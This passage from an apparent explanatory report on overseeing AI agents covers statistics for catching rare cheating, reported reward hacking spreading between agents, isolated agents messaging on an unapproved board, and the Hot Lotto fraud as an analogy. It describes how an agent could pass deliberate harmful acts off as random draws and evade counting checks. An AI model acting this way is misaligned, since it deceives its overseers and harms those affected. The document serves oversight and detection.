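| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 | 0.02% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 | practically zero |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best-behaved model, is also the hardest to catch cheating. A company that tried it 100 times would have a nearly even chance of seeing no cheating.

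The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a tester might need from 37 to 249 runs to see it cheat. An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A tester would probably see the cheating within 14 runs of that scenario, but would never see it in the others.

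A tester who has seen no misbehaviour can turn the formula round. The highest rate that would still produce *n* clean runs at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *q* this gives roughly

*q* = 3/*n*

If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a harmful act, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful acts is below about 0.3%. But at a rate just under 0.3%, it would still commit almost 3,000 harmful acts over a million decisions.

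In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each of many requests produces a particular harmful behaviour. The highest probability in the sample rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so they can extend the trend to far more requests than they tested. Their forecasts predicted whether various behaviours would emerge with up to 1,000 times as many requests. However, testers must know which behaviour they are looking for.

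These calculations assume that a tester recognises misbehaviour when it happens. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its own review of cheating by agents. If a monitor caught only half of all cases, a tester would need about 748 runs instead of 373 to have a 95% chance of catching an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs.

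A cheating rate measured on one agent may not hold for a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

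Suppose each of 256 agents had a 0.8% chance of cheating without any example to copy. There would be an 87% chance that at least one cheated, and others might then follow. Punishing the first agent to cheat may not stop the others, because most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An overseer may also have to remove the example from the agents' shared records.

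### Counting the random moves

If an agent's noise level is stated, an overseer can count its random moves and compare the total with the specification. Gambling regulators use more elaborate versions of this check. AGCO's *Random Number Generator (RNG)*, a standard from the regulator in Ontario, Canada, requires generators to pass several statistical tests. A frequency test checks how often each value appears, a runs test checks for unusual streaks, and a serial correlation test checks whether one number helps predict another.

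Counting is good at finding large deviations and poor at finding small ones. If the stated noise level is *p*₀ and the true one is *p*₁, the number of decisions an overseer needs is about

*n* = ((1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

This uses the usual 5% threshold and gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table applies it to a colouring bot that has a stated noise level of 10% and makes 200 decisions in a full game.

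| True noise level | Logged decisions needed | Full games by one bot |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 320 | 2 |
| 12% | about 1,850 | 9 |
| 11% | about 7,250 | 36 |
| 10.5% | about 28,600 | 143 |

The last row roughly shows what an overseer would face if a bot made one deliberate move in each game and logged it as random. Even 143 games would not be enough to detect this if the bot also skipped one honest random move per game, because the moves logged as random would then total exactly 10%. But an auditor who replays the draws from a verified seed can expose a single false one, and will also notice the skipped random move.

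### Comparing draws by what was at stake

An honest random draw does not depend on how much money is at stake or who stands to gain. AGCO requires that the random outputs of gaming machines be immune to influences such as the size of a bet or a player's history. An overseer can test an agent for this by grouping its decisions by what was at stake and comparing the results.

Suppose an agent has to send a random 10% of refund requests to a human reviewer, and its log for a month looks like this:

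| | Requests | Sent to a reviewer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Large refunds | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| All refunds | 1,200 | 108 | 9% |

The total looks fine, since an honest agent would send between about 100 and 140 requests to review in 95% of months. But an honest agent would send eight or fewer of the 200 large requests only about once in 700 months. Somebody should find out why the agent sends so few large requests to review.

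This test can also catch an operator who reorders the queue to give certain requests favourable random values. Every draw will match its seed, but a friend's requests will go to review too rarely. The overseer should therefore compare how often requests are reviewed for people connected with the operator and for everyone else.

The overseer should choose a few comparisons in advance, because trying many makes a false alarm likely. The designer may also have set different probabilities for different stakes, which is legitimate if the specification includes them. The test needs many high-stakes decisions, so it is unlikely to catch someone who rigs one draw a year.

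### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton rigged American lotteries on about that scale. He was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which helped run games in dozens of states, and he wrote software for the computers that drew the winning numbers.

According to a detailed account in the magazine Artful Living, each computer was supposed to take its seed from a Geiger counter, which measures radiation. Tipton added a few lines of code that bypassed the Geiger counter on certain nights. Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) lists three conditions that all had to hold:

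1. It was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December, except in leap years).
2. It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
3. The draw took place after 8 p.m.

The program then made its seeds from facts Tipton could learn beforehand, such as the machine's name and the game's range of numbers. In Hot Lotto, this cut the number of possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred. Before a rigged draw, Tipton set a test computer to the right date and time, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the results. Friends and relatives then bought tickets with those numbers. One friend, Robert Rhodes, won a Wisconsin jackpot in December 2007 and collected $783,257.72 after tax.

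The file on Wisconsin's machines was not the one the association had submitted for outside certification, which should have prevented this. Rhodes told investigators that, according to Tipton, the altered file had the same size and checksum (a short number for comparing files) as the original. This account comes from an accomplice, and Artful Living's version of Tipton's confession leaves it unclear whether the testing laboratory had approved the altered code.

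Statistical tests of the output would probably have missed the fraud too, because the generator worked properly on most nights. Only four of about 314 Wisconsin draws in the three years from December 2007 met the conditions. Laboratories acknowledge the limits of such testing. The *Certificate of Integrity* that Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) issued for another company's generator says that its findings apply only to the software and hardware the laboratory examined.

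A different test could have worked: setting the clock to a rigged night and looking for repeated results. If that night had 300 possible results, 50 trial draws would have had a 98% chance of producing at least one repeat, compared with about one in 9,000 for a fair generator. A tester who didn't know the rigged dates could have tried every scheduled draw for several years ahead. The lottery could also have recorded each Geiger reading and had someone else rerun the draw with a clean copy of the certified program. The first rigged draw would almost certainly have failed that check.

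Instead, the fraud came to light because Tipton had trouble collecting a prize. In December 2010 he bought a Hot Lotto ticket worth $16.5 million at a petrol station in Des Moines, although his job barred him from playing. Nearly a year later, a lawyer from Quebec tried to claim the money but wrongly described what the man in the station's video was wearing. Another law firm then presented the ticket on behalf of a trust whose beneficiary was a company in Belize. The Iowa Lottery doesn't allow anonymous winners, and its suspicions led to a criminal investigation.

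The investigation made little progress until officials published the video in 2014 and several of Tipton's colleagues recognised his voice. A jury convicted him in July 2015, before anyone had found the altered code. Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reports that the Iowa Supreme Court overturned this conviction because of the delays, but by then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge.

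The proof of how Tipton did it came from Wisconsin. Investigators had compared about 45,000 winning tickets from across the country with his contacts and phone records, which led them to Rhodes's prize. Wisconsin still had its old machines in storage, with the software intact. When an examiner recreated the conditions of the four suspect draws, the machines produced the winning numbers.

An audit after Tipton's arrest found that the association lacked security protocols and oversight, according to Fox Business' *Memo*. Iowa eventually stopped using any generator the association had built.

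### Keeping harmful actions out of the draw

The best defence against the excuse that a harmful action happened by chance is to keep such actions out of the permitted set, the actions that a random draw may select. Suppose the agent that needed storage space could randomly delete only its own team's temporary files. If it then deleted another team's file, a random draw could not have selected that action. A single such deletion would prove that something had gone wrong, so the overseer wouldn't need to count deletions or replay a seed.

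UK AISI similarly defines cheating as any action that goes outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit, however rarely it happens. Faisal reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity test. Under this kind of definition, the first message was already a violation, even though an average of about 58 messages each might look normal for agents that are allowed to talk.

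A permitted set removes the excuse for a harmful act but doesn't prevent the act. Preventing it requires a shield or some other control on what the agent can do. A permitted set also doesn't make rare acts easier to find. The tester still needs 373 runs for a good chance of seeing something that happens 0.8% of the time, although one sighting is then conclusive.

It also does not prevent rigging. Every set of numbers that Tipton's program drew was a permitted result, and the harm came from his knowing the numbers in advance. Similarly, an agent that is allowed either to send a refund request to review or to let it through would still do wrong if it always let one person's requests through. Only checks on the draws themselves can deal with this.

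The safeguard also depends on the designer knowing which actions are harmful. A useless temporary file may become essential once a colleague starts to use it. The permitted set therefore has to change with the situation, for example by excluding any file that someone has opened in the past month. If that rule is too loose, a genuinely random choice can again lead to a harmful deletion. The designer is then at fault for the rule, and the operator can fairly say that the agent followed it.

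### When harmless actions add up

A more serious objection is that a series of actions can do harm even if each of them is harmless. Suppose an agent schedules weekly inspections of 100 pumps and, to save labour, skips each pump with a probability of 10%. Missing one inspection does no harm, but a pump that goes three weeks without one may fail. Over a year, about four of the 100 pumps will be skipped three weeks running by chance. If the agent or its operator deliberately skipped a pump three times in a row to make it fail, the skips would look like bad luck.

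One remedy is to limit totals and sequences as well as single actions. If the specification forbids skipping the same pump two weeks running, three skips in a row can't be due to chance. The limit lowers the share of inspections skipped from 10% to about 9.1%, so the overseer has to test for the new figure. It also makes the agent a little more predictable. That doesn't matter for pumps, but under a similar rule for security patrols, an attacker would know that a gate without a guard today will have one tomorrow.

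Like shields, limits have to cover all the agents in a group together. Somebody also has to anticipate the dangerous total or sequence, which is harder than listing dangerous actions because actions can be combined in so many ways.

Another reply is to have a separate service make the draw. The agent sends its list of options to the service, which picks one, records the draw and returns the result. An agent that wanted to skip a certain pump three times would then have to wait for three unlikely draws. Gambling regulators apply a similar principle to people. AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* requires the certifier of a code review to be either an accredited laboratory or someone not directly involved in developing the device. Tipton, by contrast, both wrote the lottery software and oversaw its security.

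As with repeated commitments, the agent must not be able to discard a draw it dislikes, so the service should make one draw per decision and return the same result if the agent asks again. The service should also check the list of options, because an agent could raise the odds of skipping pump 17 by listing "skip pump 17" three times, without tampering with the random generator.

Overseers can also review whole sessions, which may reveal a harmful sequence that nobody thought to forbid. UK AISI's monitor for cheating labels an agent's full record of reasoning and actions, as well as each step. If the record shows that an agent looked up which pump was most likely to fail and then skipped that pump three times, the reviewer has evidence of intent that a count of skips could not provide.

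The monitor can make mistakes, though, and harm may build up over many sessions. Tipton's rigged draws were months or years apart, in several states, and each looked like an ordinary jackpot. Investigators saw the pattern only after combining about ten years of winners from different lotteries. To catch something similar, an overseer has to keep agents' logs for years and be able to search them together.
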